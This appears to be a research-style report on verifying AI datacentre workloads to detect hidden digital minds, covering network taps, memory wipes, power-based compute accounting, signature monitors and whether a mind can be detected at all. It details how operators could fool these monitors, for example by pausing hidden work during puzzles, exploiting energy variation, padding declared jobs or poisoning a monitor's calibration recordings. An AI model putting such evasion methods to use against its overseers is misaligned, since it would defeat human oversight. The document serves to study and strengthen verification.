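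The tap can help detect a mind being brought in, because its program and data have to enter through the link unless they were in the building before the taps were installed or the chips created them there. At full load, the 256 GPUs send out about 1,500 terabytes in six months. If an operator brought in a one-terabyte mind disguised as customer uploads, 3,000 random checks weighted by size would have about an 86% chance of hitting part of it. If the same 3,000 checks were spread over 800 groups of this size, the chance would drop to about one in 400. The verifier could improve the odds by using the manifest to request every large file, which would force the operator to mislabel the mind.

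Even a check that landed on the smuggled mind might not expose it, because an encrypted upload looks like random data. Cankaya and colleagues leave the problem of limiting hidden inbound messages to later work.

### Testing what a chip has in memory

A mind that was already on the chips when the taps were installed would not appear in any recording. The verifier can look for it with a memory challenge, asking for the contents of randomly chosen memory locations and timing the reply. If the operator claims that a particular model is loaded, the verifier can ask for pieces of it. A server takes about 0.1 microseconds to read its own main memory, and fetching the data from a different server adds 1–2 microseconds. Timing noise is usually below 0.2 microseconds, so a well-placed device should be able to tell a local read from a remote one. Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this over a network.

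A correct reply shows that the declared model is in memory, but not what else is there. An operator with a 60-gigabyte model on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory could pass every challenge and keep a small digital mind in the remaining 20.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, test whether the GPU is busy with something else. Their method assumes that neither the GPU nor the computer controlling it can be trusted. The verifier sends puzzles that take a known amount of work, such as finding an input whose hash falls below a target, or multiplying large matrices, which is most of what a GPU does for a language model. A GPU that is also running another program returns its answers late. Another test hashes data that should be in the GPU's own memory, which takes noticeably longer if the data are stored elsewhere. They report that such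 delays reveal patterns of use, but call them heuristic indicators rather than proofs.

An operator could beat the puzzles by pausing a hidden mind whenever a puzzle arrives and resuming it afterwards. The mind might not notice the pause. The verifier could send puzzles more often, but each one also takes computing away from the declared work.

### Wiping memory

The verifier can rule out a stored mind by making the operator fill the memory with something else. In a proof of secure erasure, the operator overwrites every location with random-looking data that the verifier can predict, and the verifier then asks for randomly chosen pieces. An operator who kept a mind in part of the memory would have nowhere to store the data meant for that part. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey describes tests of this method at the engineering company Amodo Design.

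Sending all the filler over the network would be slow. A rack of NVIDIA's GB200 systems can hold about 500 terabytes including its disks, which would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link. Amodo's software instead generates the filler on the machine itself, from a short seed that the verifier supplies. It computes each piece from earlier ones by the rule

piece *n* = hash(*n* joined to the earlier pieces that it depends on)

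An operator could cheat by discarding some pieces and recomputing them when asked. To prevent this, the verifier sets a deadline and asks only for pieces that take too long to rebuild by then. Amodo assumed a deadline of one millisecond, in which its test processor could compute about 40,900 hashes. For main memory, it required every requested piece to take at least 65,536 hashes to rebuild, so the processor could answer in time only if the piece was already stored.

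This security takes a lot of computation, because the machine has to compute many more pieces than it keeps. In one early version, filling 130 gigabytes would have taken 61 hours. Amodo then divided the memory into smaller sections, each with its own set of pieces, and estimated that filling all the working memory of a GB200 compute tray, a unit that slides into a rack, would take about 43 minutes. It scaled this figure up from measurements on NVIDIA's H200. The company also ran the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory along with an attached drive.

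Disks take much longer to fill. Amodo's one-terabyte test drive slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and took about 95 minutes. At that speed, the 15 terabytes on a GB200 system would take about a day. Writing to several drives at once might shorten this, but Amodo has not yet tested it.

The operator also has to wipe all connected devices at the same time, since it could otherwise move a mind from drive to drive ahead of the wipe. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo has not worked out how to erase it. The memory that holds the wiping software has to survive the wipe. Amodo expects to keep this below one gigabyte, which would still be enough to hold a language model with two billion weights at four bits each.

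A wipe clears only what is stored at the time. With taps in place, anything the operator runs afterwards has to come in through the recorded link, so a wipe gives the recording a clean starting point. Stopping for 43 minutes every week would take up 0.4% of a system's time. A weekly wipe that included the disks would take up about 14%, so a regime would probably order a disk wipe when the taps are installed and repeat it rarely.

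The two kinds of wipe would also affect a mind running on the chips differently. If the verifier wipes only the working memory, a mind that the operator has saved to disk loses whatever happened since the last save and can then resume. This is better for the mind, but it also lets the operator have a hidden population running again within the hour. If the verifier wipes the disks as well, a mind with no copy elsewhere is gone for good. An inspector enforcing a rule meant to protect digital minds could then kill every mind the operator had hidden, without learning that they existed.

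A regime could reduce this danger by announcing full wipes in advance and letting operators move minds to sealed storage first. Advance notice normally helps a cheat, but here the operator could save a hidden mind only by sending it through the tapped link or carrying a drive past the guards. The authorities would also have to make it safe for operators to declare hidden minds, for instance by promising to preserve any mind declared before the wipe and to reduce the penalty for having run it.

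## Accounting for all of a cluster's computing time

Compute accounting compares how much computation a cluster could have done with how much its declared work explains, once re-run samples have confirmed that the declared work happened. It is meant to address a gap left by taps and memory wipes. Taps record what crosses a cable, and a wipe clears memory at one moment, but neither shows what a group of chips computes in between.

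Cloud companies already keep most of the records that a simple version needs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they calculate each customer's computing as

operations = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators

and check the total against the accelerator-hours they billed. Billing records give the time and the number of chips, and manufacturers publish the peak speed. The difficult term is utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a program actually achieves. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the program, the hardware and how well engineers have fitted one to the other.

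### Why utilization varies so much

A chip reaches its peak speed only if all its arithmetic circuits are constantly busy, but they often have to wait for data. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. When a language model writes text for a single user, the chip has to read every weight from memory for each token, yet it uses each weight for only two operations, a multiplication and an addition. At 3,000 gigabytes a second, the H100 can read 1.5 trillion 16-bit weights a second, which is enough for 3 trillion operations, or 0.15% of the peak. If it serves 200 conversations at once, it uses each weight 200 times per read, and utilization rises to about 30%.

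This calculation is simplified, but it shows that chip time, like an attestation report, is a poor guide to how many conversations a chip is handling. It also means that a verifier cannot convert between hours and operations without assuming how efficiently the operator worked.

### Chip-hours explained by declared operations

Baker and colleagues describe three methods of compute accounting. The simplest starts from the number of hours that the chips were active, which electricity meters on the servers' power supply could show. The verifier then calculates how many of those hours the declared work explains:

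chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator declares one training run of 2.33 × 10²⁵ operations. Each chip's peak is 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. If the verifier assumes 50% utilization, which is common for training, the run accounts for about 6.5 million chip-hours and leaves about 0.7 million unexplained. But if the operator's software reached only 45%, the run used all 7.2 million chip-hours.

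Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a high utilization, because an operator who beats the verifier's estimate gains hours that the verifier doesn't know about. But honest operators will then often fall below the estimate. Their engineers may be less skilled than it assumes, or they may run small batches because their customers want quick answers. The weather also has a small effect. Meta saw its speed vary by 1–2% over the day while training its Llama 3 models. Undeclared hardware failures and repeated experiments would widen the gap.

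The verifier can narrow the gap by estimating what similar clusters achieve in practice, or by modeling the program and the hardware in detail. Baker and colleagues also suggest helping honest operators reach the assumed efficiency. Under a treaty between rivals, that would mean giving technology to the other side. They note, however, that the possible gains are limited and that the recipient could pay for them.

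The formula may not fit some declared work, such as a climate model or a simulation of neurons, because the efficiency of that work may have little to do with that of a neural network. A verifier needs a separate method for these cases. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to ordinary processors, doing the same task with a neural network, or developing a way to re-run it. Until one of these happens, the verifier must either trust the operator's account of those hours or count them as unexplained. The same would be true of emulated brains.

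### Operations inferred from power

The verifier can instead estimate the number of operations directly, since every operation uses energy. If *P*(*t*) is the power that the chips draw at time *t*, in watts, and *E*(*t*) is the number of operations they complete per joule, then

total operations = ∫ *P*(*t*) × *E*(*t*) d*t*

over the period in question. The declared work explains

operations explained = declared operations × (hardware operations / model operations)

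where model operations count each necessary calculation once and hardware operations include repeats. The ratio matters because of the repeated operations that save memory during training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A verifier who assumes a ratio of 1 will find a third of this honest operator's work unexplained. A verifier who allows 1.5 gives a cheat who avoids recomputing room for 5 × 10²⁴ hidden operations.

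Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could forbid recomputation beyond an agreed ratio, though banning it completely would make training much less efficient. Recomputation is less of a problem at a site that only runs finished models, because inference normally doesn't involve it.

The number of operations a chip performs per joule is harder to determine. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy per operation on NVIDIA's A100, the predecessor of the H100. It ranged from 0.79 picojoules, for 8-bit numbers that were all zero, to 19.5 picojoules, for 32-bit numbers chosen to switch as many circuits as possible. Even with 16-bit numbers only, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because of the values being multiplied. A cheater can therefore run the declared work on numbers that take little energy, let the verifier assume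 that they took more, and use the difference for other work.

Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much hidden work this allows, as a share of what the chip could do if it ran the declared number format at peak speed throughout. Let *h* be the share of that capacity taken up by declared work. Energy limits the hidden share to

*h* × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

where 0.51 picojoules is the lowest cost of a hidden 8-bit operation. The 0.26 comes from the chip's idle power, which varied by about 33 watts depending on what the chip had just been doing, or 41 watts after allowing for error in the meter. Time also limits the hidden share, to (1 − *h*) × 2, because hidden work has to fit into the hours that declared work leaves free, and the A100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The operator chooses *h*. Its best choice is 0.42, where both limits equal 1.16. A power meter would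 then fail to rule out hidden work amounting to 116% of the chip's capacity in the declared format.

This is a worst case that a real schedule might not reach, since declared work, hidden work and idling would all have to use as little energy as possible. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also built real cheating runs that used the same energy as honest ones. The most successful used 41% of a machine's capacity for hidden work and about a fifth for declared work.

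The limit falls as the verifier learns or assumes more:

| What the verifier knows or assumes, each row adding to the last | Largest hidden share |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at the operator's clock speed | 34% |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the language model calculations they measured | 7.1% |
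| The chip is never cold and empty during the period | 5.9% |

The second row depends on knowing how fast the operator's chips were clocked, and nobody has a deployable way to check that from outside. Without such a check, re-running the work hardly helps, and the limit stays near 100%. The third row's assumption might be fair if the hidden minds were agents built on ordinary language models, but it would be a poor one for an emulated brain, whose calculations could take less computing time.

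Kimpson and colleagues also consider the case where hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, which lowers the first row to 66% and the second to 23%. They justify this assumption by pointing out that nobody can train a frontier model with 8-bit numbers. But operators routinely run finished models with 8 bits or fewer, so this argument doesn't help a verifier looking for minds that have already been trained.

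All these figures come from one GPU model and from the chip's own energy counter. An outside meter would also pick up cooling and power conversion, which would widen the range. Baker and colleagues expect that a small margin of error might require a sensor on every AI chip, which means millions of sensors. One meter per rack would be cheaper, but the verifier would have to estimate and subtract the power used by everything in the rack besides the AI chips.

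An operator could also hide work more subtly, because power readings may fit several explanations. For example, they might fit either 100 units of training or 200 of inference on one server, and either 200 units of training or 100 of inference on another. Baker and colleagues point out that the operator could declare the 100-unit option on both servers but do the 200-unit option on both, hiding 200 units of work. They suggest requiring operators to assign jobs to the servers that do them most efficiently, so that no honest operator would declare that combination.

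### Matching a workload's physical signature

The third method uses the pattern of a chip's activity over time:

chip-hours explained = chip-hours whose measurements match the expected pattern of verified work

The pattern, or physical signature, might be the rise and fall of the chip's power draw or of the traffic in and out of it. The verifier can learn what to expect by running the declared program on similar hardware, modeling it, or recording the operator's own chips while they do known work.

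Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the last of these on a single H200. A clamp around the power cable recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU trained a small language model, served it to users or sat idle. Kimpson fitted a program to recordings of the permitted work (serving and idling), with no examples of training, and had it flag any five-second stretch that looked unusual.

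The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained hidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. In one disguise, training ran alongside the declared serving and used its spare capacity. In another, training alternated with serving. Over a day of recordings, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of this alternating training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

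In April 2026, Ansari could find no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power, so this is an advance. But if every chip in the 10,000-chip cluster triggered one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 27,000 a day. The rate is imprecise because it comes from a single alarm, but it would have to be thousands of times lower before people could investigate every alarm.

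The method depends on the quality of the recordings of permitted work. If they leave out something the operator does legitimately, such as idling, the monitor may raise constant alarms, which at least alert the verifier to a problem. If the operator runs forbidden work while the inspectors are recording, the monitor can learn to accept it. Kimpson added 18 stretches of training, a minute and a half in all, to the 340 that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed every stretch of one kind of hidden training and raised no extra alarms on permitted work. Tests with ordinary, undisguised training did not reveal the fault, because the monitor still caught more than 99% of it.

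The greater difficulty for digital minds is that Kimpson looked for training among serving, whereas a mind built on a language model would probably run as serving. Its signature could therefore closely resemble that of the chatbot the operator declared. If the operator used the same program for both and changed only the weights, the verifier might have nothing unusual to find. Kimpson did not test this case. Baker and colleagues also leave open whether an operator could compress a declared job into fewer hours while keeping its signature, and use the time saved for other work.

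Measuring the whole building's power use would be even less informative. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated using a power meter to detect the rhythm of a large training run, in which thousands of chips compute and then communicate together about once a second. The method detected at least 96% of five-minute stretches of training when the operator did not try to hide it. But a thousand separate minds would have no common rhythm, and the simulation treats the service that answers users as harmless background. An emulated brain spread over many chips might have a rhythm, though probably a faster one than the method is designed to detect. To hide training, an operator would have to vary the work in each step, which raised the computing needed to reach the same result by 93–267% in small experiments. An operator running minds that are already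 trained would not need this extra computing, because there is no training to slow down.

### Padded and repeated work

In all three methods, an operator can free computing time for hidden work by exaggerating the declared work. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this. The operator could claim to have run a job more often than it did, or submit a program full of calculations that don't affect the result and then skip them. It could also declare a model whose answers it can predict with less computation than running the model would take. Re-running a sample may not expose any of these, because the declared program produces the declared results.

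A verifier could check for near-duplicate jobs and allow only a few, because an honest operator would store a result rather than calculate it twice. It could also search programs for useless calculations, which Baker and colleagues consider the hardest part, and require the operator to reproduce intermediate values as well as final answers.

The rule on duplicates would need changing for digital minds. If every run of a mind counts separately, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest, an operator who ran the same mind ten times should declare all ten runs. A verifier who dismissed nine of them as padding would undercount the minds, but one who accepted all ten without evidence would let an operator claim nine runs that never happened and use the time for something else. The verifier would therefore need separate proof of each run, perhaps from the signed workload certificates that some proposed chips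 would produce.

### From unexplained time to a number of minds

Suppose the verifier's estimate for the 10,000-chip cluster is uncertain by 10%. Then 720,000 of the 7.2 million chip-hours over the 30 days could have gone to undeclared work undetected, the equivalent of 1,000 chips running hidden work the whole time.

Let *c* be the number of accelerators needed to run one mind at human speed. The hidden population could be as large as 1,000/*c*, or 1,000/(*c* × *s*) if the minds run at a fraction *s* of human speed and the chips have enough memory to hold them all. The values of *c* in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

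| Accelerators per mind (*c*) | Hidden minds at human speed | Hidden minds at a tenth of human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

A cluster can run more minds if each runs more slowly, but together they live through the same amount of subjective time. Speed therefore matters for a law that caps the number of minds, but not for one that caps the total amount of experience.

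Minds that run only part of the time have a similar effect. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) counts AI systems with traits such as stable goals and a consistent personality, and expects "virtual friends" to be active for about six hours a week. If an operator spread these hours evenly across the week, the same accelerators could support 28 times as many virtual friends as the table shows.

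Nobody knows the right value of *c*. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) draws on estimates from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second and uses 10¹⁶ as a rough unit for one human brain, but warns that this much computing would not necessarily reproduce a mind. At an H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, 10¹⁶ operations a second takes five accelerators, so the 1,000 unexplained accelerators could run 200 minds. At 50% utilization, each mind would take ten, as in the first row of the table. An emulation might need far more. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites a 2008 study whose upper figure was 10³⁰ operations a second, which would take 500 trillion H100s. The bottom row of the table would apply if one chip ran a hundred conversations and each counted as a mind.

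### How small the margin would have to be

The calculation also works backwards. To rule out *N* minds in a cluster of *A* accelerators, the verifier has to explain all but a share

*N* × *c* × *s* / *A*

of the computing. Suppose a law treats 1,000 minds at human speed as a large population. In the 10,000-chip cluster, a margin of 10% is just enough if each mind needs one accelerator. If each needs ten, a thousand minds would fill the whole cluster, and even a crude check would notice. If a hundred fit on one accelerator, the margin has to be 0.1%.

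Random errors in the estimates for individual chips mostly cancel out in a large cluster. If each chip's estimate were off by 10% at random, the total for 10,000 chips would be off by only about 0.1%. An error in the assumed utilization or energy use does not cancel out, because it affects every chip in the same direction. Errors that the operator causes on purpose do not cancel out either.

None of the reported results reaches 0.1%. The cheating runs that Kimpson and colleagues built hid 41% of a chip's capacity from a power meter. Their best limit on hidden work, 5.9%, would leave 590 accelerators' worth undetected if it held for every chip in the cluster. That is too little to run 1,000 minds that need an accelerator each, but enough to run 59,000 if a hundred fit on one. The 5.9% limit also depends on knowing the clock speed and on assumptions about what the hidden work is. Kimpson's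 99.9% detection rate is the share of five-second stretches of hidden training that the monitor flagged on one GPU. It doesn't measure how much extra serving would go unnoticed, so it can't be compared with the 0.1% target.

Compute accounting could also miss 100,000 small minds even if it did everything Baker and colleagues ask of it, because a thousand accelerators running for one month is a smaller violation than their methods are meant to catch.

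The margin matters even more across many clusters. In one of Shiller's scenarios, which uses the small language model Llama-2 7B as the benchmark, 0.01% of the world's AI computing in 2030 could support 44 million digital minds. If verifiers had accounted for every AI chip in the world to within 10%, the unexplained share would be a thousand times larger, enough for 44 billion.

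## Deciding whether a verified workload contains minds

If the re-runs, taps and accounting all work, the verifier knows which programs ran on the 10,000 chips, on what data and for how long. It still has to decide whether any of those programs was a digital mind. Philosophers disagree about whether performing the right computation is enough to produce a mind. If it isn't, even a perfect record of what the chips computed could not settle the question, so a regime that relies on such records has to assume that the right computation is enough.

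How much the records help depends on whether the workload is a declared brain emulation, a fleet of ordinary AI agents, or some other program in which a mind arose.

### Emulations, agents and minds inside other programs

A declared emulation is the easiest to judge. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an emulation of high enough fidelity would be conscious. An inspector can work out whose brain was emulated, how many copies ran and how much time passed for each from the brain scan the program loaded, its rules for updating each neuron, its saved states and its speed. These records don't show how much detail an emulation needs before it is a mind. One program might treat all 86 billion neurons of a human brain as simple switches, and another might simulate a cubic millimeter of cortex down to its molecules. A law could avoid this question by counting any simulation of more than, say, a tenth of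 a brain as a mind. An inspector could apply that rule using only the scan and the program.

For a fleet of agents, the useful records are the hash of the model, the number of conversations in each batch, the hours each agent was active and the files it kept between sessions. These records can show how many agents ran and for how long, but not whether any of them is a mind. Because the agents share one model, the answer is probably the same for all of them. If a panel of experts sees a 2% chance that a model's agents are minds, and a site runs 200,000 of them, the expected number of minds is 4,000, but the real number is almost certainly either zero or 200,000. In *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, Saad suggests taxing models according to how likely they are to matter morally, perhaps weighted by how widely companies deploy them. Experts would have to estimate that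 likelihood, but the chips' records could be used to measure deployment.

Minds inside another program would be the hardest to find. Bostrom calls harm to such minds "mind crime." Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes two ways it could happen. First, an AI predicting the behavior of a man called Fred might model him in such detail that the model is itself a person. If Fred might be unhappy, the AI could run thousands or millions of unhappy versions of him and delete each one when new evidence counts against it. According to the article, even a model that represents a range of possible people, without exactly imitating a real one, might do enough person-like computation to be conscious. Second, a component of an AI, such as the one that allocates memory, might be reflective enough to be a mind itself.

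In this case the model's hash identifies only the host program, and the batch size counts only the host's conversations. Any evidence of minds inside the host would be in its intermediate values, so the verifier would have to re-run it and work out what those values represent. The records do limit how much computation any such minds could use, since they cannot use more operations than the host does. Bostrom and Shulman think that a significant degree of consciousness takes significant computation, so if they are right, the records also limit how much consciousness the host could contain.

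### What the records show about possible markers

Nobody has a direct test for a mind, so a verifier would have to look for indirect signs. Saad lists several "markers", features that current AI systems typically lack and that might make future systems more likely to matter morally. A verifier with a program's code, a log of its memory use and recordings of its traffic could look for them as follows.

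| Marker | What it means | What the records can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Later stages of processing feed back into earlier ones | Loops in the program, and values that it keeps and reuses | Whether a loop in software is enough |
| Continual learning | The system keeps changing with experience | Weights whose hash changes during use, and files that grow between sessions | Whether notes in a file count as learning |
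| Global workspace | Specialized parts share information through one limited central store | A central store that programmers built in | A store that the network developed during training |
| Higher-order representation | The system represents its own mental states | Very little | Whether any internal values do this |
| Embodiment | The system senses and acts through a body | Sensor and motor signals on a tapped link, and code for a simulated body | Whether a simulated body is enough |

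*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) distinguishes recurrence as a feature of the algorithm from recurrence as a feature of the physical parts and how they affect each other. A programmer can see the first kind as a loop in the code, but the program doesn't show the second. If the physical reading is right, the verifier would need to study the chip's circuits, and the same program could be conscious on one chip and not on another.

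Integrated information theory takes the physical view, tying consciousness to how strongly a system's parts influence one another as a whole. *Consciousness* (2014), an article based on this theory, concludes that a feed-forward copy of a human brain, in which signals move from layer to layer and never return, could pass for a person and yet have no consciousness. A feed-forward network can closely match the behavior of one with loops, at least over a limited number of steps, though it usually needs many more nodes. Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory because it can assign a system high or low consciousness whatever its psychological abilities. They expect the truth to be closer to global workspace or higher-order thought theories.

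Those theories are no easier to apply. Hoel (2025) mentions a neural network design, the Perceiver, that other researchers think has the properties of a global workspace. An inspector could recognize that design from its code. If a network developed its own internal organization, the inspector would need a principled way to tell which functions imply a workspace, and the article on toy models reports that no such method exists. Higher-order representations are harder still to identify, because they would consist of unlabeled learned values. Saad suggests looking for them with interpretability techniques, which try to work out what a network's internal values stand for. A verifier would need access to the model itself to do this, perhaps in a sealed auditing room.

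Continual learning is the marker that chip records could check best, and it would be decisive if the argument in Hoel's *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) is right. On Hoel's account, scientists could test a theory of consciousness by using it to predict a system's experience from its internal workings, then comparing the prediction with the system's behavior, including what it reports. Hoel imagines replacing a language model with an enormous lookup table that gives the same output as the model for every input. If the model is conscious and the table is not according to the theory, the prediction has changed while the behavioral evidence has stayed the same, which Hoel counts as a refutation. If the theory depends only on inputs and outputs, its predictions can never disagree with the behavior, so nobody can test it. Hoel concludes that no testable theory could find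 today's language models conscious, and therefore that they are not. Hoel argues that theories requiring continual learning escape the problem because a fixed substitute cannot stand in for a system that changes with use.

If Hoel is right, a verifier could conclude that none of the fleet's 200,000 agents is conscious by checking that the hash of their weights was the same on January 1 and June 30. The last step of his argument is weak, because a failure to find a testable theory shows that the models lack consciousness only if the truth about consciousness is testable. Someone who doubts this can accept the rest of the argument and still worry that the agents are conscious.

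The rule would also need a precise definition of learning. An agent with fixed weights can keep notes and read them later. Saad thinks this kind of memory might provide some of the benefits of continual learning without being a marker. An operator might instead retrain the model every night on the day's conversations. The hash would then change once a day, and the records would show when, but lawmakers would have to decide whether 180 small changes in six months amount to one mind that learns.

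### Creating only minds that people can understand

Saad and the philosopher Adam Bradley have proposed a way around these disputes. Under their strategy, Access Monitor Prevent, people would create an advanced digital system only if they could know what it experiences.

A digital system passes the test for access if a series of small changes could lead to it from the brain of a normally functioning human being, with each step replacing no more than a tenth of the whole and preserving the organization that determines behavior. The laws of nature must allow these replacements, but nobody has to carry them out.

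The reasoning behind the test adapts an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. In his thought experiment, surgeons gradually replace a person's neurons with chips that do the same job while the person looks at a red apple. If the all-digital brain at the end had very different experiences, such as seeing green instead of red, the experience would have changed at some point along the way. If the surgeons then switched back and forth across that point, the apple would seem to flicker between red and green, but the person would sincerely report that nothing was happening, because the brain's organization had never changed. Saad and Bradley find it implausible that a rational person could miss this. They conclude that a system that passes the test has experiences similar, though perhaps not identical, to a human's.

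The remaining steps are to monitor the system and keep it out of the states that accompany suffering in humans. Its operators could shield it from harmful stimuli or change how it processes them. They could not remove the part of the brain that produces pain, because small steps might no longer connect the result to any normal human.

To apply this strategy to a declared emulation, inspectors would need evidence that the emulation preserves the right level of organization, and a monitoring program that runs beside it and recognizes signs of suffering as they occur. An attestation report could show that the approved monitor had started. Re-running samples afterwards to check for suffering would be a poor substitute, because the emulated person might suffer again during the check. The strategy still depends on knowing which level of organization matters, and Saad and Bradley allow that it might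 be above or below that of whole neurons.

The strategy forbids advanced AI agents without deciding whether they are minds, because machine learning produces systems organized very differently from brains. Saad and Bradley don't define "advanced" precisely, but they place pocket calculators below the boundary and systems with human-level general intelligence above it. They were unsure about GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Today's models are far more capable, so the rule would probably forbid most of what AI companies now sell, at enormous cost.

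### What Rice's theorem rules out

Computer scientists sometimes suspect that a test for minds is impossible in principle because of a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. One such property is printing the number 7 for at least one input. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

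Rice's theorem does not cover properties that depend on how a program reaches its output, and many theories hold that having a mind is such a property. *On The Computability of Detecting Machine Consciousness* (Hertel, 2025) illustrates this with two programs. One accepts every input immediately. The other first runs the simplest possible conscious program and then accepts every input. They compute the same function, but only the second is ever conscious, so consciousness is not a property of the function and the theorem does not apply. The example assumes that programs can be conscious and that not all of them are. It also assumes that behavior alone does not make a mind. If it did, the theorem would apply.

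Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, reaches a similar conclusion about other traits, such as being moral or safely contained. Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a procedure for detecting a trait exists.

Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a procedure that is right about every program. An inspector can still judge particular programs correctly and answer "don't know" about the rest. A verifier's task is also easier than the one the theorem describes, because the run has already happened. The chips carried out a finite number of steps between January and June, and the records cover all of them.

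Hertel does prove a different kind of limit, which is that a perfect detector of consciousness would itself have to be capable of consciousness. Suppose a perfect detector were never conscious. Someone could then write a program that gives its own code to the detector and does the opposite of the answer. If the detector answers "conscious", the program stops, and if it answers "not conscious", the program runs a tiny mind, so the detector is wrong either way. The proof relies on a program written to defeat the detector, so it doesn't show that an imperfect detector would do badly on ordinary programs.

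Hertel finds that a perfect detector is possible in principle if it only has to judge a fixed number of a program's steps. It would simulate a physical computer running the program and check whether the laws of nature that produce consciousness came into play, but nobody knows those laws. Hertel also assumes that a simulated mind is a mind, so the detector would create any mind it detected. An inspector who re-runs a suspected emulation under a complete ban faces the same problem.

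### Approving programs instead of searching for minds

A single mistake in a search for minds can do a lot of damage. If operators submit 1,000 programs, ten of them minds, and the test detects nine of the ten, the operator of the missed mind may copy it onto 10,000 chips.

An allowlist permits only approved programs, so an inspector never has to prove that a program is a mind. *Nonperson predicate* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes the kind of test that an allowlist needs, which returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". The test may return "don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never clear a person. Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed it to stop an advanced AI from accidentally creating people in its own computations, but a verifier could also apply it to declared workloads.

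Arbital points out that a test that cleared only the empty program would be safe but useless. The hard part is safely clearing programs that people want to run. No test can safely clear a whole class of programs if the class is general enough to carry out any computation. Arbital's example is a gravity simulator. A large enough system of orbiting bodies could act as a computer, and that computer could run a person.

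Entries on the list therefore have to be narrow. "Language models" would be too broad, and so would an attested server that can run any model. An entry might name one set of weights, a maximum conversation length and a maximum number of copies, and forbid any change to the weights while the model is in use. It would also have to specify which other programs the model may start, because an agent that can write and run its own code could otherwise use its approval to run anything. A user might still ask an approved model to imagine a person in great detail, so if minds can arise inside other programs, the approval has to cover the model's inputs too.

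Another approach is to list forbidden kinds of mind. Arbital argues that this is weak when the program is an AI pursuing a goal. If the rules block the most effective ways of modeling people, the AI will look for the next best one, which is unusually likely to be a loophole that creates a person in a way nobody imagined. Arbital suggests designing AIs that don't model human minds in detail at all.

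Theories of consciousness conflict, so whoever writes the allowlist has to choose which ones count, and could choose wrongly. A panel that followed integrated information theory would clear a feed-forward copy of a human brain, which a panel that judged by behavior would call a person. Bostrom and Shulman note that many theories, taken literally, make extremely simple systems slightly conscious, so a panel that gave every theory a veto might have to reject a thermostat.

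Saad outlines a middle course in which the requirements rise with the probability that a system matters morally. Companies could immediately deploy a model with few markers. A model with more markers would need further evaluation, and one above a higher threshold would need a license. To get a license, the company might have to preserve the model's weights, interview it about its welfare, record how people treat it and let it leave conversations. This would cause fewer needless refusals than an allowlist, but it would let in some systems that might be minds. Saad adds that any such scheme needs measures to stop developers from exploiting loopholes in the definitions.

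Kimpson's monitor of a GPU's supply current is a physical version of an allowlist, since it learns only what permitted work looks like and flags the rest. A gap in such a list can cause too many alarms or too few. The monitor uses its recordings both to learn the permitted patterns and to set the threshold for an alarm. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings entirely, the monitor raised too many alarms. When Kimpson trained it only on a model writing text but included idling in the recordings that set the threshold, the unfamiliar idling pushed the threshold up. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no false alarms that might have exposed the fault.

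Kimpson found that a verifier can catch this error by testing the monitor on known training. The working monitor flagged all of it, and the faulty one flagged 0.17%. A verifier looking for minds has no equivalent check, because there is no undisputed digital mind to test the monitor on.

### Classifiers and scientific programs

Most automatic classifiers learn from examples of each kind of work, including the forbidden kind. Ansari reports that classifiers using measurements such as power draw and network traffic identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. These tests took place in cloud environments where nobody tried to fool the classifiers. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no one had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion.

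Two groups have since done so. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that NVIDIA GPUs already report, such as temperature, power and memory use. Its classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy on nine types of GPU. Rahman and Tajdari also devised 20 families of methods for disguising training, and tested the classifier on each family after training it on the other 19. It caught fewer than 90% of the disguised runs in five families, and about 43% in the hardest. These results assume that the operator can't forge the readings.

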